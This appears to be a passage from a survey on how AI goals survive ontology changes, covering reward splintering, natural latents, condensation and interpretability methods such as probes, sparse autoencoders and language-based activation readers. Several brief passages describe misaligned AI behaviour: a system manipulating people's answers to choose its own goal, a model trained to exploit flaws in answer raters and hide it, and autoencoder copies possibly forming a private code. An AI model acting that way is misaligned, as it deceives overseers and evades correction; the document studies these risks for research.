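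*Reward splintering for AI design* explains how a goal can break down without a scientific revolution. Armstrong argues that most labels stand for a collection of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, say that they are happy and remember their own lives. But someone with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever.

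The choice of boundary matters more when the label is part of a goal. If people decided that anyone who cannot form new memories is not truly happy, an AI system that maximised happiness could sacrifice the happiness of such people to other aims.

Suppose a system gets a reward whenever a user clicks a button to say they are happy with an interaction, and it learns that users who click almost always smile too. "Maximise clicks" and "maximise smiles" both fit its training data, much as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds examined so far. The goal splinters only when the system meets cases where the two differ, such as users who smile but leave without clicking. A system can also create such cases itself. For example, a system whose goal is to enforce the law may become powerful enough to change it.

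Armstrong proposes a test for this. The system considers several possible rewards and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the labelled examples. It works out the best score it could achieve on each reward separately and takes the weighted average of these scores. It then compares that average with the best score it could achieve on the weighted mixture of all the rewards.

For example, suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight and the system has three options. One scores 1 on clicks and 0 on smiles, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. The best score on each reward separately is 1, so the average of the two is 1, but the best score on the mixture is 0.8. The gap of 0.2 shows that the two rewards now conflict. If some option scored 1 on both, the gap would be zero, and it wouldn't matter which reward people had meant.

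Once the gap passes a threshold, the system can become more cautious, for instance by favouring options that do reasonably well on every plausible reward. It can also ask people to label cases where the rewards disagree. De Blanc's method instead produces a single utility function, and the agent cannot tell from a value such as 0.503 that it should ask anyone.

Detecting the change matters because people may not notice it themselves. In a 2011 typology that Pärnpuu reproduces, Armstrong rated a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the utility function as the most dangerous kind, because it would be hard to detect. He saw no danger in an AI system that could no longer understand the world at all.

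Asking people how to extend a goal has limits. A capable system may be able to predict their answers, and if different questions would lead to different rewards, it can choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. Armstrong suggests giving it labelled examples of manipulative and honest questions, but it may eventually be able to get any answer with questions that count as honest. He thinks people would then have nothing more to teach it, and it would have to extend the goal by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

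## When is a translation guaranteed between agents with different models?

De Blanc's method looks for the best map between two models, but it requires both models to exist already, and even the best map may be poor. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies which of an agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into any other model that makes the same predictions, even one that nobody has thought of yet.

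### Same predictions from different variables

The obstacle to guaranteed translation is indeterminacy. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers do and still disagree about what their sentences mean. Wentworth and Lorell start from his similar claim about scientific theories. Two models can make exactly the same predictions yet have very different internal structures.

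Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1. Each reports 0 half the time, and the two agree in 99% of cases. At least three models predict this:

- The first sensor's report is a fair coin toss, and the second sensor copies it with a 1% error rate.
- The second sensor's report is a fair coin toss, and the first sensor copies it with a 1% error rate.
- Both sensors report a hidden fair coin toss, and each independently gets it wrong about 0.5% of the time.

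All three models give the same probability to each pair of reports, so sensor data cannot distinguish them. The hidden toss is a latent variable, a quantity that explains the observations but is not itself observed. In the other two models, one of the reports serves the same purpose. The models also differ in how they treat the first sensor, which is sometimes wrong in the third model but has nothing to be wrong about in the first.

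Statisticians meet the same problem in factor models, which explain many measurements, such as scores on a set of tests, by a few hidden factors, such as abilities. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats the factor model as a minimal version of a generative neural network. Even someone who knows the number of factors and has chosen one of the many equivalent sets of axes for them cannot recover the factors exactly from the data.

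### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with their own latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

The first of the theorem's two conditions is mediation. A latent Λ (lambda) mediates between observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, that is, if P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ). For example, someone who knows the bias of a die learns nothing more about the next roll from earlier ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, because a latent that doesn't would leave part of the relation between the observations unexplained.

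A variable R is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that any small patch reveals it. A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and redundant.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ mediates and R is redundant. Given any value of Λ, the observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R. If R takes the value r with probability p given that value of Λ, then both equal r with probability p × p, because they are independent, and also with probability p, because they are always equal. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of R.

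Alice is guaranteed a translation if her latent is natural, because a natural latent is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent is. A natural latent also mediates, so it determines every redundant variable. If both agents use natural latents, each latent therefore determines the other, and the two latents differ only in how the agents label their values.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because conditioning on X₁ trivially makes the two observations independent. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

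### Natural latents and the meet

Each observation divides the possible outcomes into cells, one for each value it can take. Like a shared concept, a redundant variable cannot separate outcomes within a cell of the meet. The most informative redundant variable is therefore the label of the meet's cell that contains the outcome. The entropy of this label is Gács and Körner's common information.

A natural latent determines every redundant variable, so an exact natural latent must be this label or a relabelling of it. An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent within each cell of the meet. Equivalently, their common information must equal their mutual information, as in the example from the dit documentation.

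A simpler case is a toss of three fair coins, S, A and B, where X₁ consists of S and A, and X₂ consists of S and B. The meet divides the eight outcomes into two cells of four, one for each value of S. A and B are independent given S, so S is a natural latent. Bob might use S and A together as his latent, or all three coins, but every latent that explains the observations has to include the value of S. If Alice instead used S and A together, she would lose her guarantee, because Bob could use S alone and would be unable to recover A.

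The oil example has no exact natural latent, even at the original exchange rate. Let X₁ be the dollar report and X₂ the yuan report. The $30 interval that contains the price is redundant, but it does not mediate between the reports. For instance, when the interval is "$60 to $90", the dollar report "$60 to $70" rules out the yuan report "¥500 to ¥600". The interval leaves about 0.67 of the 3.99 bits of mutual information unexplained, so neither agent could use it as a complete explanation of how the reports are related. Any mediator still determines the interval, because the theorem requires only that the interval be redundant.

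### Approximate natural latents

The two sensors also have no exact natural latent. All four pairs of reports can occur, so the links connect all the pairs and the meet has a single cell. Only a constant is redundant, and it does not mediate because each report gives about 0.92 bits of information about the other.

The first sensor's report comes close, however. It mediates exactly, and X₁ determines it exactly. Someone who sees only X₂ will guess it correctly 99% of the time, which leaves an average uncertainty of

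H(X₁ | X₂) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

The theorem has a version for such cases:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known. The first term on the right is the mutual information between the observations given Λ, and the other two measure how far R is from being redundant. If all three terms on the right are zero, Λ determines R.

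*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the paper, proves a result of this kind in a few lines. One way to prove it is to split the uncertainty about R given Λ into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(R | X₁). The removed part is at most the unexplained mutual information plus H(R | X₂).

For the sensors, the inequality guarantees that any exact mediator leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the first report. If Bob uses the hidden toss, about 0.046 bits remain, because the toss matches the first report 99.5% of the time.

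Wentworth and Lorell work through a larger example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts by thinking every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median unless the bias is close to one half.

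The first batch determines its own median exactly. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doubles the larger of these two redundancy errors, so they conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Adding the two errors instead, as in the inequality above, gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

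In this example, neither the bias nor the median is a natural latent in the strict sense. Carol cannot compute the exact bias from any number of flips. The median is a single bit, so it can explain at most one of the nearly four bits of mutual information between the batches.

Temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at thermal equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one chunk by observing those in another, as long as the two chunks are not too close together. The temperature therefore also approximately mediates between them.

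### What the guarantee assumes

The agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If they disagree about them, the guarantee can fail completely. In the example with three coins, suppose Bob wrongly believes that X₁ and X₂ are unrelated. A constant then explains everything he expects to see, so his model needs no variable for S.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between those parts, the new theory's variables determine any natural latent of the old one. This could help with ontological crises. An agent whose goal referred to a natural latent would know that the concept had a counterpart in the new model, although the agent would still have to find the counterpart.

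The theorem shows that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it gives no method for finding the counterpart. The function could be complicated, and Bob's latent may include every variable inside his model. An opaque neural network could therefore contain a human concept in this sense even if no single part of it corresponds to that concept.

The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Suppose four instruments report S, A, S and B. If the first two reports form X₁ and the last two form X₂, the shared coin S is a natural latent. But if the first and third reports form X₁ and the second and fourth form X₂, the two observations are independent. The only natural latent is then a constant, and the theorem guarantees nothing about S.

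The division of the data into observations also affects how good an approximate guarantee is. Treating each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate observation gives a poor bound, because the bound grows with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another, since each half gives nearly the same estimate of the die's bias.

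Wentworth and Lorell accept that some pairs of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Where one exists, the theorem doesn't prove that an agent will use it, but they give two informal reasons to expect that it will. A system that predicts some observations from others, and can pass along only limited information, has a reason to pass on the smallest variable that mediates between them. A system that has to cope with losing any single input has a reason to track what the other inputs also reveal. They also point to evidence that separately trained neural networks form similar representations.

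An agent may also prefer an ontology because it wants others to understand it. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) treats guarantees of translation as one of three kinds of explanation for why agents prefer, for example, ontologies in which a water bottle is a thing and its left half is not.

### A failed proof and its replacement

In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell also used a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic. A stochastic latent must mediate between the observations, and once we know either observation, the other must add no information about the latent. Neither observation has to determine the latent.

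A commenter on one of their posts gave the example of a temperature that affects both a mirror and a person's skin. Suppose the mirror fogs up at the same temperatures that cause goose pimples. We can then learn as much about the temperature from either sign as from both, but neither is enough to determine it exactly.

The guarantee is weaker for stochastic latents. According to *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, Alice's latent is then only a stochastic function of Bob's, so knowing his gives only a probability for each value of hers. But the mirror example also contains an ordinary natural latent, namely whether the mirror fogs up at the given temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a nearly deterministic natural latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does.

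In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell could not repair. This does not affect the translation theorem in *Natural Latents*, because its proof does not use the conjecture.

A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which he had produced with the help of language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some function of the observations has a total error (mediation and redundancy combined) of at most C times that of the best stochastic latent, where the constant C is the same in every case.

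Lorell proved this for C = 1,771. The failed proof was for C = 9, and his numerical tests suggested that the true value is about 2. Commenters have since reported machine-checked proofs that C can be as low as 96 but cannot be below 1.948. One of them has also reported a version for more than two observations, with a bound that depends on the number of observations.

The size of C matters in practice. If C is 96 and a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the guarantee is only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a yes-or-no variable can carry. If C were 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits.

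One commenter wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy error can grow by a constant factor. A reply written by the AI model Claude Opus 5 showed that this stronger result is false, using an example equivalent to the two sensors. A latent that reveals the first report on a random 1% of occasions and is blank otherwise has a redundancy error of 1% of 0.081 bits, or about 0.0008 bits.

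Because this latent mediates slightly better than a constant, its deterministic replacement cannot be constant. Any non-constant function of the two reports has a redundancy error of at least 0.081 bits, a hundred times the latent's. The four possible pairs of reports can be arranged in a ring where neighbouring pairs share a report. A non-constant function must change value at least twice around the ring, and each change adds half of 0.081 bits. If the latent revealed the first report even less often, the ratio would be larger, so no fixed multiple of the latent's error bounds the replacement's.

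### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for what a set of observations share. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with systems of latent variables, including ones that are relevant to only some of the observations.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. In the mathematical version, the questions are the given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the amount of text.

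We can apply this to the three coins by treating X₁ and X₂ as the two questions. The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to fetch:

| Notebooks | For X₁ | For X₂ | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S with both tags, A and B with one tag each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| one notebook with S, A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| one with S and A, another with S and B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first arrangement reaches the minimum in every column, which makes it a perfect condensation. It has a separate notebook for S, the natural latent.

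The sensors allow only an approximate condensation. One notebook can record the first report and carry both tags. Another can record whether the second sensor made an error and carry only the tag for the second report. Answering a question about the second report alone requires fetching both notebooks, which takes 1.081 bits, although the report has an entropy of 1 bit. The excess is the same 0.081 bits as before.

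Eisenstat proved that agents with perfect condensations of the same variables can translate between them. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that a latent, bundled with every latent that has all of its tags plus others, determines the corresponding bundle in the other agent's system. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case, with one shared latent and no latents that have additional tags.

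Gillen and Chiang also show that any approximate natural latent can serve as an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation yields a natural latent for any group of its variables, but usually only a weak one. Recovering a weak natural latent may require all but one of the variables in the group, rather than a single variable.

The main example is a set of 36 points in four clusters, which are arranged in two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the full set just as well, but does badly on most smaller sets because it has to retrieve points that have little to do with the ones it is describing.

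The agreement theorem also covers imperfect condensations, but information can then leak from one latent into related ones. We may therefore need a larger set of one agent's latents to recover the other agent's concept.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes looser conditions, under which any sufficiently large set of relevant observations nearly determines a latent, although a single observation may not. If the latents also depend on sufficiently different sets of observations, two agents' latents should match one to one. Otherwise, each of one agent's latents should still be determined by a small set of the other's. The survey describes these results informally, without proofs.

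It illustrates the second case with a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random at each step. Two agents could summarise the same path by recording its position at different times, each starting with a few widely spaced times and then adding more in between. Their recorded positions would not match one to one, but a few of one agent's would be enough to estimate any of the other's. Similarly, in a picture of a tree, a latent for the tree's shape and a latent for one branch may depend on too many of the same points to separate cleanly.

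### Does naturalness depend on the observer?

One objection to natural latents is that the variables that seem natural depend on what an observer cares about. We can sort the possible states of a gas by pressure, or by the position of one molecule. We can learn essentially nothing about that molecule's position from the pressure, so someone who cared only about the molecule would seem to have no use for the concept of pressure.

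But this person could not predict the molecule's position for long. Collisions magnify even tiny measurement errors, so the observer can soon predict nothing about the position beyond what the gas's temperature, pressure and volume imply. These three quantities summarise nearly everything that a realistic measurement now can reveal about the gas later. The observer can ignore some of this information, but cannot predict better by tracking something else.

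This reply makes naturalness depend on an observer's senses instead of their interests. Someone with much more precise instruments would make different observations, and perhaps have different natural latents. The definition allows for this, because a latent is natural only with respect to a particular X₁ and X₂. Once those are fixed, whether a latent is natural depends only on probabilities.

Defenders of natural latents can add that agents that begin with different senses and interests might end up able to understand much the same concepts. Capable agents can extend their senses. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they can build thermal cameras. And an agent that does not yet know what it will need has a reason to learn concepts that are useful for many goals. This prediction about how agents develop is plausible, but none of the theorems proves it.

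A concept such as pressure can stand out as natural only because of how the world behaves or because some purposes count for more than others. We can't pick out natural concepts by counting the possible purposes they are useful for. Suppose that every partition of the states counts as a purpose, namely finding out which of its cells contains the true state. If two partitions have cells of the same sizes, we can turn one into the other by exchanging states, just as "green" turned into "grue". The same exchange turns each purpose that the first partition serves into one that the second serves equally well, so both are useful for the same number of purposes.

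Demski prefers to interpret the given variables in condensation as questions that matter to the agent, which makes the role of interests explicit. *Condensation and relevance* describes a good representation as one in which a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question. No other arrangement does better than a perfect condensation on any set of questions, so how often each question comes up makes no difference. Two agents with the same list of questions can therefore agree on their concepts even if they have different priorities. But the agreement theorem does not cover agents whose lists differ.

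## How are human concepts found inside a neural network?

The theorems about natural latents and condensation can show that another model determines a concept, but not where in the model it is. In a neural network, researchers usually look in the activations. Their methods differ mainly in what a person must supply before the search. Probes and concept activation vectors need examples that people have already sorted by the concept. Sparse autoencoders need only the network's activations, and people name the results afterwards. Two methods from 2026, Natural Language Autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, turn activations into words.

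### Probes and concept activation vectors

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents "oil above $100". The researcher runs the model on thousands of news reports, records the activation that one layer computes for each, and labels each report "yes" or "no". A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Training finds the weights that fit the labels best. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along it. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

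Concept activation vectors use such a direction to measure whether a concept affects the network's output. Kim and colleagues introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). In their example, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The researcher then calculates whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra" on each picture of a zebra. The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

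Both methods can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note that methods starting from human labels are especially good at sampling the overlap between human categories and a network's representations. These methods give little information about the network's other representations, which may include distinctions with no human counterpart.

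### Black or white, mine or theirs

A probe's success can also depend on the choice of labels, as experiments with the board game Othello showed. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares in the order they were played, and the model had to predict a legal next move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained only on games that began with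 three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, but the best nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, though not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" (the opponent's), instead of "black" or "white". The best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. The new labels suit the network's task because the rules are the same for both players, so knowing which discs belong to the player about to move is enough to work out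 which moves are legal.

For a square with a disc on it, there are four combinations:

| State | Disc | Player to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | mine |
| 2 | black | white | theirs |
| 3 | white | black | theirs |
| 4 | white | white | mine |

Someone who thinks in colours has the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, and the relative labels give the partition {1,4}, {2,3}. The overlaps between these cells connect all four states, so the meet of the two partitions has a single cell. The inner translation of "black" into relative labels is empty, and the outer translation covers every state. This case has the same structure as the two coins, where Carol knew only whether they matched.

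But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate perfectly. If black is to move, only states 1 and 3 remain, so "black" means "mine" and "white" means "theirs". If white is to move, only states 2 and 4 remain, so "black" means "theirs" and "white" means "mine". Two partitions that share only trivial concepts can therefore still be translated exactly into each other if both sides know a third fact.

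The third fact also explains why linear probes failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × p = 1. If the network stores m and p as directions, a linear probe can compute only am + bp + c from them. To recognise black discs, this total must be positive when m and p are both 1 and when both are −1. Adding these two totals gives 2c, so c must be positive. To recognise white discs, the total must be negative in both cases where m and p differ. These two totals also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights meets both requirements, but a nonlinear probe can succeed because it can multiply m by p.

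The failed probes' accuracy of about 75% fits this explanation. On average, roughly half the squares in a game are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about three quarters of the time.

Later work has supported the relative representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" also work on a network with only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout, and reported up to 99% accuracy with a method that needs no labelled examples. The models also learned similar board features, although whether separately trained networks generally learn similar features is a broader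 question.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda and colleagues had to guess which labels would work. A sparse autoencoder avoids this step by learning a list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations alone. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, each fᵢ is a non-negative number, and b is a constant. A direction and its number together form a feature, which is active for a given input if fᵢ is above zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), that keeps most features inactive. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a list that can have many more directions than the activation has numbers.

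*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* uses dictionaries with about 16,400 features for each layer of a small Google model, of which between 13 and 23 are active on average. People or other language models then name each feature from the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

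A feature's label can be a poor guide to the information the feature carries. In the study of the small Google model, researchers tried to match classes from engineers' written ontologies by comparing the features that the classes' descriptions activated. With short English descriptions, the correlation with the correct matches was 0.09. It rose to 0.39 when they kept only the features that the English description shared with its French translation, and averaged their strengths. Yet for one description of the class "Author", the features that remained after this kind of averaging had automatic labels about the token (a word or piece of a word) "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter N, none of which suggests an author.

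### Splitting and absorption

The researcher has to choose the number of features, and the choice affects which concepts appear. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues, describes a small dictionary with a single feature for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same network had three base64 features instead, an effect called feature splitting. One was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encoded ordinary text.

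If features always split cleanly, a larger dictionary would divide a smaller one's features into narrower ones, for example by replacing "oil below $60" with "oil below $30" and "oil from $30 to $60".

Larger dictionaries often break this pattern through absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead and also carried the information about the first letter.

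The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, s for "starts with S" and w for everything else about the word. A dictionary with entries for s and w needs a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A dictionary that replaces w with a combined direction, (s + w)/√2, can reconstruct "short" with that entry alone, at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). This reconstruction is just as accurate and has a smaller penalty, so training favours the second dictionary. Words such as "snake" still activate the entry for s.

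In the oil example, absorption would leave a dictionary with the features "$40 to $50" and "below $60", with the second inactive whenever the price is from $40 to $50. No information is lost, because the price is below $60 exactly when at least one of the features is active. But a person who named the general feature after its strongest examples and relied on it to warn of low prices would get no warning at $45. Any union of cells in a partition counts as a concept, so the partition doesn't distinguish a dictionary whose feature has this gap from one whose feature doesn't.

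In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether there could be one correct dictionary, with a complete list of features that have no simpler parts. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace similar features in the smaller dictionary, while others improved its reconstructions when added, so it had been missing information.

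Many directions in the larger dictionaries were also combinations of others. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary instead of on activations. For example, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of basic units, and suggested either looking for such units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

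The Einstein example shows that a finer feature need not be more basic. In a partition, smaller cells are more basic because every concept is a union of them. But in a dictionary, a feature that covers fewer cases may be a composite, as "flying mammal" combines "flies" and "mammal" in formal concept analysis. A larger dictionary can therefore be more specific without coming closer to a set of elements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists the instability of features between training runs among the method's failure modes.

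### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. The researchers start from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs a reconstruction of the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

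They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Before the main training, they teach both copies to work with summaries of text written by another model, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

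An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The two copies could develop a private code in which "cheese" stood for "Russian", and the reconstruction would be just as good. In early experiments without the preparatory summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score increased.

To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

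The descriptions have led to discoveries that people could check independently. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. Researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

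In another test, AI agents had to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour. Its makers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that rate AI answers, and to hide this. With a Natural Language Autoencoder, the agents could succeed without the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general text didn't reliably help, because it had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The result depended on the layer, and autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't reveal that idea.

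The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general themes were more often true than specific ones, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But they could check only statements about the text, not those about the model's own processing. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain. Using it takes a lot of computation because each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens.

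### The Jacobian lens and J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that also produces words but takes less compute. It finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

Let h be an activation at some layer and position in a text, and let h′ be an activation in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The matrix of derivatives ∂h′/∂h describes how a small change in h would change h′. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts and call the average J. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J, then apply the step the model uses to turn a final-layer activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the description of the activation.

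Averaging over many texts removes the effect of any particular one. Almost any activation might lead to a given word in a single text, but a direction that raises the word's score across many texts is more plausibly a representation that the model could put into words.

The method gives every token a direction in each layer. J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by adding nonnegative multiples of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations but strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. When they replaced only the part in J-space, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced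 only the rest, which carried about 93% of the variance.

The lens can also reveal intermediate steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in the readings from intermediate layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

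Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the method. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The readings also list concepts without their relations, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected.

### A concept can be present but unused

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a wide range of information contained in activations. But finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it, because the probe may compute the concept itself. For example, the moves in an Othello game determine the board, and a short computer program can work out the board from the moves. A powerful enough probe could in principle learn that program and recover the board from any activation that preserved the list of moves.

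One safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. In Li and colleagues' study, nonlinear probes on such a network were wrong on more than 25% of squares, so the low error on the trained network came largely from its training. Another safeguard, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to assign words random labels and train a probe to predict them. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the network represents.

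Neither safeguard shows that the network uses the concept, so researchers also intervene on its activations. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations for a square that held an opponent's disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The model's choice of moves therefore depends on the direction the probe found.

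The model may not rely only on its board representation to choose moves. Late in the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But changing the board representation still changed its moves in these positions, so it probably uses both methods together.

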